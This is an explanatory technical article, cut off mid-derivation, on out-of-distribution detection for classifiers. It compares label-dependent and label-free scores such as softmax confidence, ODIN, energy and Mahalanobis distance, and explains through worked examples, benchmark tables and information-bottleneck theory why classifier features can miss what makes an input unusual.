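# Out-of-distribution detection with and without class labels: when classifier confidence misses what makes an input unusual

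## What is out-of-distribution detection, and where do class labels enter it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the distribution that produced the model's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs and then receives a photo of an airplane. The classifier can only output "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separated the two animals in training. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and should flag the airplane, so that the system can decline to answer or hand the image to a person.

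Statisticians have studied anomaly detection for decades. Classical methods often treat all the normal data as one class and ignore any finer labels, as Du, Sun and Li (2024) note in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* OOD detection in deep learning instead grew out of classifiers, after Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that a classifier's confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs.

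### From an image to a verdict

The encoder of a neural image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A final layer turns the features into logits, one raw score for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the only classes are "cat" and "dog", logits of 4 and 1 give probabilities of about 95% and 5%. Because the probabilities must add up to one and there is no "neither" class, the classifier divides all the probability between cat and dog even when the image shows an airplane.

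A detector adds a score and a threshold. The score is a single number for how normal the input looks. Some detectors compute it from the logits, for instance by taking the largest softmax probability. Others use the features, for instance by measuring how far the image lies from the training images. The detector then classifies the input as ID or OOD by comparing the score with the threshold.

Detection depends on how the scores of ID and OOD inputs compare, so the size of a score can mislead on its own. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, but a real digit still received higher confidence than a patch of noise about 90% of the time. A confidence of 91% therefore means little until it is compared with the same classifier's confidence on ordinary inputs, and practitioners usually set the threshold from ID data.

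### Measuring a detector

Two metrics are the most common in the literature, and we can compute both from a small invented example. Suppose we have 20 pet photos and 5 airplane photos, and we use the classifier's confidence as the score. One pet photo scores 0.55, another scores 0.70, and the other 18 score above 0.90. The airplane photos score 0.51, 0.60, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random ID input as more normal than a random OOD input. The example has 100 possible pairs of one pet and one airplane. The detector scores the pet as more normal in 94 of them, so its AUROC is 94%. Random guessing would give 50%.

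FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Here a threshold of 0.70 accepts 19 of the 20 pets and two of the five airplanes, so the FPR95 is 40%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rule of thumb, which they call debatable, that rates any AUROC above 90% as "excellent", so a detector can earn that rating and still accept two of the five airplanes.

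Papers differ on which group counts as "positive", so their FPR95 values may not be comparable. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive, which gives the FPR95 just described. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers about 40 detection methods, treats OOD inputs as positive. FPR95 is then the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags at a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD inputs. With only five airplanes, the detector must catch all five to reach 95%. This takes a threshold above 0.85, which also rejects the two lowest-scoring pet photos, so the same detector on the same photos now has an FPR95 of 10%. Swapping the positive group doesn't change AUROC as long as the sign of the score is also reversed.

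### New classes, new appearances and degrees of resemblance

Inputs can differ from the training distribution in two ways. Semantic shift introduces new classes, such as airplanes for the pet classifier. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In medicine, the change may be a different scanner. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) includes a COVID benchmark with training images from one source and test images from other hospitals or machines.

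*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift in terms of an input X and its label Y. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not the set of labels. Semantic shift changes P(Y) and also P(X), because new classes bring new pictures. This makes the two kinds of shift hard to separate in practice. An airplane photo differs from a pet photo in background and colours as well as subject, so a detector might flag it only because of the blue sky.

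Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the ID data, and Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, illustrate three grades with image datasets:

- Far OOD inputs look very different. A model that learned handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) receives a colour photo of a truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes.
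- Near OOD inputs look similar. A model that learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 receives an apple from CIFAR-100, a sister collection with a hundred classes.
- Adjacent OOD inputs belong to held-out classes of the very same dataset. A model learns from photos of faces with some expressions left out, and then receives one of the missing expressions, perhaps on a face already familiar from training.

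For their adjacent benchmark, Yang, Yu and Desell hold out a random quarter of a dataset's classes. The task is a little less new than they suggest, because researchers in the neighbouring field of open-set recognition had often split a single dataset, for instance with six classes of CIFAR-10 as ID and the other four as OOD. Zhang and colleagues describe this practice and criticise its small scale. Yang, Yu and Desell make a stronger contribution with their argument for why such cases matter outside the laboratory. A dataset of diseases assembled today contains no disease that first appears next year, and scans of the new disease may resemble the old scans in almost every respect.

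Papers draw the line between near and far OOD differently. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, uses "far" only for datasets that differ obviously in style as well as in class. By that rule FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, is near OOD for handwritten digits, because the backgrounds are alike. But Du and colleagues use a dog as their example of far OOD for a model that knows two breeds of cat. For ImageNet-1K, a dataset whose 1,000 classes are too varied to sort by meaning, Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD test sets by how well existing detectors had done on them, so detectors score lower on near OOD there partly because of how the sets were grouped.

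### Two definitions of the task

Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether a test example comes from a different distribution from the training data, and Li and colleagues judge detectors by the same criterion. Yang, Yu and Desell ask the narrower question of whether the input's label was absent from training. Most recent work on image classifiers leans towards this narrower question. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. Zhang and colleagues likewise count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution.

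An input can be OOD by one definition but not the other. If a classifier learned to recognize dogs only from daytime photos, a photo of a dog at night is OOD by the broad definition, and a detector is right to flag it. By the narrow definition, the flag is a false alarm. Conversely, a rare disease may occur in the population from which a hospital drew its training scans but, by chance, in none of the sampled patients. A new patient's scan showing the disease comes from the same distribution as the training scans, but it is OOD by the narrow definition because the classifier cannot output that diagnosis.

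Zhang and colleagues noticed that earlier papers had not formally defined OOD and supplied a definition themselves. Their distributions are over pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. A second distribution is OOD with respect to the training distribution if, for any share δ below one, some region of pairs holds more than δ of the second distribution's probability and a vanishing amount of the training distribution's. This means the two distributions hardly overlap. In their example, the pair (car picture, "car") has zero density in a dataset of animals.

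Because the label is part of the pair, a new facial expression on a familiar face also counts as OOD, even if the pictures alone would overlap. Read literally, the definition also makes a pencil sketch of a dog OOD for a dataset that contains only photographs, since no such pair occurs there. But elsewhere the paper counts dogs in unfamiliar styles as ID. The paper's formal definition is closer to the broad definition than its benchmark is.

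Disputed inputs are common in some well-known test sets. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the collections that researchers commonly use as OOD data for ImageNet-1K. Leaving unclear cases aside, 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species showed an object from one of the ImageNet classes. Some overlaps were plain from the class names (Places has "hayfield", ImageNet has "hay"), and others were accidental, like the zebras among the pictures of striped textures. These images come from a different source, so they could count as OOD under the broad definition. Under the narrow definition they are mislabelled, and they penalise good classifiers. For example, a strong model confidently recognised the oranges in the background of a flying fox photo, which the benchmark would count as an error. On Species, more than 85%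 of one strong detector's supposed false positives contained an ID object.

The right definition depends on what the system is for. Yang, Zhou and colleagues suggest a definition that covers both, in which a detector should catch inputs to which the model cannot generalise or its designers do not want it to. For an ordinary image classifier, that means new classes. For a medical classifier, it may mean any image from an unfamiliar scanner, because the designers want the model to be conservative. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) adds that covariate shift runs along a continuum, from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the classification task ill-posed even though the set of classes has not changed. That seems correct, and it counts against any rule that a detector should always ignore changes in appearance.

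### Three places where labels enter

Class labels can be used to train an OOD detector's encoder or to compute its score. Outside the detector, they can also be used to decide which inputs count as OOD. A detector is label-dependent if its features or score depend on the class labels of the ID data, and label-free if neither does. Some detectors do not fit neatly into either category.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline. It depends on class labels both to train the encoder and to compute the score, which is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely labelled class.

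SSD (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) is at the other end. Its encoder learns from unlabelled images through a surrogate task, which is to match two altered copies of the same picture and keep them apart from other pictures. The score is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, allowing for how widely the data spread in each direction. The score needs at most groups of similar images, which a clustering algorithm can find without labels. In a variant, SSD+, images with the same label count as matches during training but the score still relies on clusters, so a method can use labels to train the encoder without using them in the score.

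A zero-shot detector is harder to classify as labelled or unlabelled. Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, needs no ID images. It uses CLIP, a model pretrained to match pictures with their captions on 400 million pairs, to compare a new image with short sentences that contain the class names. Someone must still list the classes, and a caption such as "my dog on the beach" provides much of the same information as a label. Yang, Yu and Desell discuss zero-shot detectors as a branch of unlabelled detection, but also say that their theory does not extend to CLIP's pretraining, because that pretraining involves labels.

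| Detector | Labels in the encoder's training | Labels in the score |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Class labels of the ID images | Confidence in a labelled class |
| SSD+ | Class labels of the ID images | None |
| MCM | No ID labels, but captions of other images | Class names, with no labelled images |
| SSD | None | None |

MCM also shows how labels define the task. Ming and colleagues define OOD relative to the named classes, not CLIP's training data. With "cat" and "dog" as the classes, an airplane is OOD no matter how many airplanes were in CLIP's pretraining data. If "dog" is removed from the list, every dog photo becomes OOD too, even though the network hasn't changed.

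A detector without labels cannot always be right under the narrow definition, whatever threshold it uses. Suppose a training set contains ten people, each photographed smiling and frowning, and a test image shows one of them looking surprised. The image is OOD by the broad definition, since nobody in the training distribution looks surprised. By the narrow definition, the answer depends on the labels. If they name expressions, the image belongs to a new class and the detector should flag it, but if they name people, the class is known and the detector should let it pass. A label-free detector receives the same images in both cases, so it gives the same output, which is wrong in one of them.

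## How do softmax confidence, ODIN and Mahalanobis scores work?

The best-known label-dependent detectors compute a score from an already trained classifier without changing its weights. They differ mainly in which part of the network they use. The encoder computes features h(x) from an input x, and the final layer computes N logits, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, from those features. MSP, ODIN and the energy score start from the logits, while the Mahalanobis score, its relative variant and the nearest-neighbour distance start from the features. For all of them, a higher score means a more normal-looking input.

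### Maximum softmax probability

To compute MSP, the detector passes the image through the network once and keeps the largest softmax probability:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The threshold is the only thing to tune. The network uses class labels during training to learn which logit to raise for which image. The detector doesn't need the test image's label.

The resulting number measures how sure the classifier is about its choice among the classes it knows. Li and colleagues phrase this as "Is the model uncertain about which ID label to assign?" The number doesn't measure whether the input came from the training distribution, so a blurred photo that could show a cat or a dog gets a low score even though it is in-distribution.

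Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score to detect both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs. On CIFAR-10, it separated the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%, and it separated CIFAR-10 images from photos of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. It did less well when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. For a text classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics, the AUROC for detecting posts on five held-out topics was 75%.

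### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax score and added two adjustments, a temperature and a small change to the image. Their detector, ODIN, works as follows:

1. Divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax, and call the largest resulting probability S(x; T). At T = 1 this is the MSP. A large T pushes all the probabilities towards 1/N.
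2. Compute the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, the gradient shows whether a higher or a lower value would make the classifier more confident.
3. Move every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises confidence: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
4. Run the altered image x̃ through the network and use S(x̃; T) as the score.

ODIN uses labels exactly where MSP does, in the classifier's training. Step 2 needs only the class that the network predicts.

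It isn't obvious why a temperature helps, since it seems only to squash the scores together. For example, a classifier with the classes dog, cat and truck might produce the logits (10, 8, 0) for a real photo of a dog and (4, 1, 1) for an unfamiliar image. At T = 1, the MSP is 0.881 for the dog photo and 0.909 for the unfamiliar image, so MSP ranks them in the wrong order. The dog photo scores lower because its cat logit is close to its dog logit, even though the network assigns almost no probability to truck.

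At T = 2 the order has already reversed, with the dog photo scoring 0.73 and the other image 0.69. At T = 1000 the scores are 0.3347 and 0.3340, which is a tiny gap, but detection depends only on the order of the scores.

The reason is that exp(z) is close to 1 + z when z is small. At high temperature the softmax score is therefore approximately

S(x; T) ≈ (1 + g(x)/T) / N, where g(x) is the largest logit minus the mean logit.

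For the dog photo g is 10 − 6 = 4, and for the unfamiliar image it is 4 − 2 = 2. Once the temperature T is large, raising it further changes the scores but not their order, and Liang and colleagues prove that the detection error approaches a constant. In their experiments, raising T above about 100 brought little further benefit.

They also found this pattern in a real network. For a dog photo from CIFAR-10, the cat logit was close behind the dog logit, while the car and truck logits were far lower. For an image from TinyImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes, one logit was large and the rest were close together. High temperature helps to the extent that ID images tend to have logits like the dog photo's and OOD images tend to have logits like the TinyImageNet image's. This tendency is an empirical finding and might not hold for another dataset.

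With two classes, changing the temperature alone doesn't change how the score ranks inputs. The score is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the two logits, so it rises with d at every temperature. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that two scores have the same AUROC on every possible pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Two such scores also have the same FPR95. For a cat-and-dog classifier, any gain from ODIN must therefore come from its change to the pixels.

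That change raises log S by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Liang and colleagues observed that when an ID and an OOD image have equal softmax scores, the ID image tends to have the larger gradient, so the same small step raises its score more. ODIN's score therefore reflects both the classifier's confidence and how much a small change to the image can increase it. Both still depend on how the classifier chooses among known classes.

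ODIN's headline result used a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped TinyImageNet images. FPR95 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. But Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images held out from that dataset, so the detector was tuned on examples of the data it was supposed to detect. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) later changed the search for ε so that it needs no OOD data.

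Liang and colleagues reply that the choice of tuning images appears unimportant, and their cross-checks mostly support this. The exceptions include tuning on cropped images from LSUN, a collection of scene photos, which gave an FPR95 of 14.9% instead of 7.5% on resized TinyImageNet images. All of these checks still used some OOD images for tuning.

In the same paper, Liang and colleagues also tested ODIN on adjacent OOD, where new classes resemble the old ones. They trained on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and treated the other 20 as OOD. For the DenseNet, ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%, even with settings tuned on the held-out classes.

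### The energy score

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) replaces the softmax probability with a score that keeps the overall level of the logits. *MM++* (2026) gives this score as T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T). At T = 1, the dog photo scores 10.13 and the unfamiliar image 4.09, and log MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Adding 10 to every logit raises the energy score by 10 but leaves MSP unchanged, because MSP depends only on the differences between logits. The energy itself is the negative of this score, which is why *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) describes it as lower for familiar data. The same paper notes that the method works on a classifier that is already trained, or with extra training on OOD examples that widens the energy gap between familiar and OOD data. Without that extra training, the method uses labels only to train the classifier,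 as MSP does.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, argued that softmax can be very confident about an abnormal input simply because the input lies far from the boundary between classes. They proposed measuring distance in the feature space instead:

1. Run the training images through the encoder and average the features of each class i to get a class mean μᵢ.
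2. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix C from what is left, pooling all the classes. C records how much features normally vary around a class mean in each direction.
3. For a test image, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean: Dᵢ(x) = (h(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μᵢ).
4. Use −minᵢ Dᵢ(x) as the score, so that an input far from every class mean scores low.

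This method uses labels twice, first to train the encoder and again in step 1, which requires each image's class. The score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest known class, relative to the normal spread.

An example with two encoder features shows how this differs from confidence. Suppose there are equal numbers of cats, centred on (0, 0), and dogs, centred on (10, 0). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 respectively. Input A has the features (4, 0) and input B has (0, 2).

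For A, the squared distance is 4²/2² = 4 to the cats and 6²/2² = 9 to the dogs, so its score is −4. For B, it is 2²/0.5² = 16 to the cats and 10²/2² + 16 = 41 to the dogs, so its score is −16. B is closer to the cats than A is in ordinary distance (2 against 4), but it differs from them in a direction in which the training images hardly vary, so the Mahalanobis score ranks B as much more unusual than A.

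MSP ranks A and B in the opposite order. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with these means and this shared covariance, the ideal classifier's confidence depends only on the difference between the two squared distances. That difference is 5 for A, which gives a confidence of 0.92, and 25 for B, which gives more than 0.9999. B's second feature is what makes it unusual, but it adds 16 to both squared distances, so it cancels out of the difference and has no effect on the softmax output.

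Lee and colleagues also use the link between Gaussians and softmax to justify the method. If each class has Gaussian features with a shared covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. They conclude that the features of a softmax classifier "might also" be Gaussian. This doesn't follow, since other distributions can produce the same form. But they have some evidence for it, because assigning each test image to its nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier.

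The class means may not matter very much. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version that ignores the classes and fits one Gaussian to all the training features, and found that it detected OOD inputs as well as the original did. In the example above, one Gaussian for cats and dogs together has the mean (5, 0) and variances of 29 and 0.25. B's squared distance from it is 16.9 and A's is 0.03, so B still stands out. This version is still label-dependent, because the encoder was trained with labels. It becomes label-free if the encoder is also trained without labels, as in SSD.

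### What the 2018 results rested on

The version of the Mahalanobis score that set records had two additions. One was an ODIN-style change to the pixels, this time in the direction that raises the Mahalanobis score. The other was an ensemble that computed a score at several layers of the network and combined them with learned weights. For a ResNet (another convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographed house numbers, the additions did most of the work:

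| Detector | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5 |
| ODIN | 13.5 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 45.5 |
| Mahalanobis with pixel change | 7.7 |
| Mahalanobis with pixel change and layer ensemble | 3.6 |

The plain distance beat MSP but was far behind ODIN. Lee and colleagues tuned the full method on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset under test, and used the same images to set the weight of each layer.

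They anticipated the objection and repeated the experiments, replacing the OOD tuning images with adversarial images, which are ID images altered to fool the classifier. They say that performance held up, and for many pairs of datasets it did, but not for the pair behind their headline figure, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN. When both detectors were tuned on LSUN images, the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 9.1% against ODIN's 54.4%. With adversarial tuning, it still did better than ODIN, but by a smaller margin, 43.4% against 68.4%.

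### Relative Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours

The relative Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), subtracts a background distance from the usual distance to each class. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes the class distances as Dᵢ(x) and the background distance as D₀(x), the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels. The input's score is −minᵢ (Dᵢ(x) − D₀(x)), which measures whether the features fit some class better than they fit the training set as a whole. The 2021 paper reports AUROC gains of up to 15% over the plain distance on a genomics benchmark.

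The subtraction also has a drawback. In the cat-and-dog example, A's relative distance is 4 − 0.03 = 3.97 and B's is 16 − 16.86 = −0.86, so B now looks more normal than A. The two classes have the same mean along the second feature, so the class distance and the background distance contain the same term of 16, which cancels. This happens in every direction in which the class means coincide, once the features have been rescaled by the shared covariance. It may be an advantage for near OOD, because many of those directions contribute only noise. But if an input is unusual only in ways unrelated to the classes, relative Mahalanobis discards the evidence, much as softmax does.

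The nearest-neighbour score drops the Gaussian assumption. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), the detector divides each feature vector by its length, stores the results for the training images, and scores a test image by the negative distance to its k-th closest stored vector. This calculation doesn't use labels, and the score measures only whether the training set contains enough images with similar features. Fast search methods can handle very large collections in milliseconds, but the detector must store the training vectors, whereas the Mahalanobis score needs only the means and one matrix.

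### How the scores rank now

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares a new detector with these older ones on the OpenOOD benchmark. The figures below are AUROC in percent. The CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 columns are for convolutional networks, and the ViT-B/16 column is for a transformer, a more recent kind of network. The dash marks a missing result, and the paper's main tables leave out the energy score.

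| Score | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-1K, near (ResNet-50) | ImageNet-1K, far (ResNet-50) | ImageNet-1K, near (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet-1K, far (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 73.5 | 86.0 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 74.8 | 89.5 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 79.0 | 92.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 77.0 | 86.4 | 80.1 | 92.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 71.1 | 90.2 | 74.1 | 90.8 |

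The earlier ranking of these scores mostly does not hold here. ODIN does worse than MSP on near OOD in all four convolutional benchmarks that Yahiaoui and colleagues report, including the two missing from this table. The layer ensemble that did well in 2018 has an AUROC of 49.7% on near OOD for ImageNet-1K, which is about chance. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) called MSP "nontrivial to surpass", and on near OOD with the ResNet-50, the best of the other scores here is only one point ahead of it. Relative Mahalanobis is the most consistent of the five on near OOD.

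The plain Mahalanobis score varies the most across networks, from close to chance on one to well ahead of MSP on another. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace much of this variation to the assumption that each class's features are Gaussian. If they were, the feature vectors in a class would have nearly the same length, because they have so many dimensions. In some networks, however, the lengths vary widely, both within and between classes.

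Long feature vectors then look far from every class mean and short ones look close, whether or not the input is OOD. The score therefore misses some very easy cases, such as images of a single flat colour, which often produce short vectors. On NINCO, a near-OOD test set for ImageNet, one transformer had an FPR95 of 58.2% with the Mahalanobis score. Another, which classified ImageNet slightly less accurately but had well-behaved feature lengths, had 31.3%. Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means and covariance, and report consistent improvements across 44 ImageNet models.

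How a network was trained also affects how well these scores work, even when its design stays the same. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors, including all six of these scores, on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different recipes. No detector was best on every version. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard recipe, and then fell slightly. Some recipes that raise accuracy, such as blending training images together, also made the outputs for ID and OOD inputs overlap more, which hurt scores based on those outputs more than scores based on the geometry of the features. It therefore makes little sense to rank these scores without naming the network and how it was trained.

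### What no score can restore

The detector can compute MSP, energy, both Mahalanobis scores and the nearest-neighbour distance from h(x) alone. Two images with the same features also have the same logits and the same distances to everything in the training set, so they get the same scores. Suppose a cat-and-dog encoder responds only to ear shape and snout length, and an airplane happens to produce the values of a typical cat. The airplane then gets the typical cat's score under all five formulas, and no threshold can separate them. Li and colleagues point out that moving from features to logits cannot help, since the logits are a function of the features. That step can only lose more information, as it did with input B.

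ODIN and the layer ensemble are partial exceptions. ODIN's gradient depends on the whole path from pixels to output, so two images with identical final features can still receive different scores. The ensemble uses earlier layers, which may retain a difference that the last layer has dropped. But both methods depend on the same classifier. If none of its layers responds to a property of the image, that property cannot affect the score through either the gradient or the distances.

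## Why would a classifier's features miss what makes an input unusual?

A classifier's training loss depends on its logits and the correct labels. A network can therefore reach the same loss whether or not it responds to a property that never helps tell the known classes apart. For example, Li and colleagues trained a small network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then tested it on images of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

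This argument shows that a classifier can do without a property, but not that training removes the property from the features. The theory in this area mostly addresses that gap.

### One label and two properties

Suppose every input has a class property s and a domain property d, and two classes, A and B, are equally common. In each class, s is normally distributed with variance 1, with mean −2 in class A and 2 in class B. The property d is independent of s and has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. A test input with s = 2 and d = 10 is unlike anything in training, because its d is ten standard deviations from the mean.

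As in the earlier cat-and-dog example, the property that has the same distribution in both classes cancels, and the ideal classifier is left with

log-odds of B = [(s + 2)² − (s − 2)²] / 2 = 4s.

For the test input this is 8, which gives a confidence of 0.9997. Half of the genuine members of class B have a smaller s and therefore a lower confidence. If a set of OOD inputs had d = 10 and the same distribution of s as the training data, softmax confidence would distinguish them from ID inputs no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 50%.

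Whether a distance score does better depends on the encoder. An encoder that keeps only s puts the test input on B's mean, at a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the best possible score. An encoder that keeps both properties puts it 10 standard deviations away, at a squared distance of 100, compared with an average of 2 for members of class B. Both encoders support the same ideal classifier, so we can't tell from its accuracy or confidence which encoder training has produced.

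Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues gave an earlier version of this example in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). In their version, the sign of the first property sets the class, apart from a little label noise, and the test input is (1, 1000). They call it "feature collapse" when a model maps OOD inputs onto the features of ID inputs.

They also asked whether a detector should flag such an input at all. If the two properties are medical measurements, a very abnormal second value presumably matters. If the second property is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training data alone can't show whether the second property matters. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more generally that no method can guarantee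 performance better than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions are relevant. The input with d = 10 is OOD by the broad definition, but the harm from missing it depends on what d measures.

### Sufficient features and the information bottleneck

Information theory gives a way to state what an encoder keeps. The entropy H(a) measures the uncertainty about a variable a, and for a fair coin it is one bit. H(a|b) is the uncertainty about a that remains once b is known. The mutual information of the two variables is the difference:

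I(a; b) = H(a) − H(a|b)

It is zero exactly when a and b are independent.

Let x be an input, y its label and z its features. The features are sufficient if I(x; y | z) = 0, meaning that once z is known, x gives no more information about y. A sufficient z is also minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient representation. In the example, both s and the pair (s, d) are sufficient. Only s is minimal, because s is a function of the pair but d is not a function of s.

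The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, turns the search for minimal sufficient features into an optimisation problem. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement*, describe it as a trade-off between the fidelity of a representation and its complexity. The loss is

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where the first term penalises information about the input, the second rewards information about the label, and β sets the exchange rate. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, half of each in colour and half in black and white, and the labels name the animal. With β = 2, the possible encoders compare as follows:

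| What the features keep | I(x; z) in bits | I(z; y) in bits | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour or black and white | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The encoder that keeps only the animal has the lowest loss. This loss penalizes the encoder for keeping properties that don't help with classification. An ordinary classification loss has no such penalty, so the rest of the argument depends on whether ordinary training discards those properties anyway.

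### The domain feature collapse theorem

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, apply the bottleneck to datasets from a single domain, such as X-rays or satellite photos. They define domain features x_d as the smallest set of features that determines an image's domain, and they require these to be independent of the class features x_y. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

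- The input consists of x_d and x_y, which are independent.
- The class features determine the label, and every training image has the same domain label.
- The encoder is deterministic, so the input fixes z.
- The features z are sufficient for the label and minimise the bottleneck loss L.

The conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0, so the features carry no information about the domain features. The proof runs roughly like this:

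1. Because x fixes z, I(x; z) equals H(z), the entropy of the features.
2. All sufficient features carry the same information about the label, I(z; y) = I(x; y). The second term of L is therefore the same for all of them, and the one with the smallest H(z) wins.
3. H(z) cannot be smaller than I(x; y), and features computed from x_y alone can reach that minimum.
4. Features computed from x_d alone contain nothing about the label, so they are not sufficient. Features that mix the two must store the label information and some independent information about x_d as well, which takes more entropy. Only features that depend on x_y alone remain.

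Yang, Kar and colleagues give the example of a model that might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because colour never mattered in training.

The proof establishes more than its authors discuss. At the minimum, H(z) equals I(z; y), so H(z|y) = 0 and the label alone determines the features. A perfectly compressed encoder therefore loses everything that varies within a class, such as pose, lighting and breed, as well as the domain. Real encoders don't reach this extreme. If they did, the features would not vary around their class means, and the Mahalanobis score, which divides by that variation, would be undefined.

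### From the theorem to a real detector

The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that x_d is independent of everything that determines the label. This assumption makes x_d useless to the classifier, and the theorem adds that complete compression deletes useless information. In real images, features like x_d are hard to separate from those that determine the label. A network that finds a shadow on a lung probably relies on edges and grey levels typical of X-rays, so its class features would also respond oddly to a colour photo.

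Compression is the other strong assumption. The theorem holds for a network that reaches the minimum of the bottleneck loss, and ordinary training minimises a different loss. Yang, Kar and colleagues call the collapse "inevitable" and attribute it to optimisation itself, but they accept that full compression may not occur in practice.

Even if both assumptions hold, I(x_d; z) only measures a relationship within the training data. An encoder could output s when d is between −6 and 6, and 1,000 otherwise. On practically any training set from the two-property example, its features would carry no information about d, but the input with d = 10 would still stand out immediately. For a linear encoder, z = as + bd, however, zero information does force b = 0, so the features ignore d everywhere. Whether features that carry no information about the domain in training will also fail to respond to a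 new domain therefore depends on how the network extrapolates, which the theorem does not cover.

For partial compression, Yang, Kar and colleagues turn to Fano's inequality, which relates information to unavoidable error. Suppose someone guesses which of K values a variable v has, using features z, and is wrong with probability p. Then

H_b(p) + p log(K − 1) ≥ H(v) − I(v; z),

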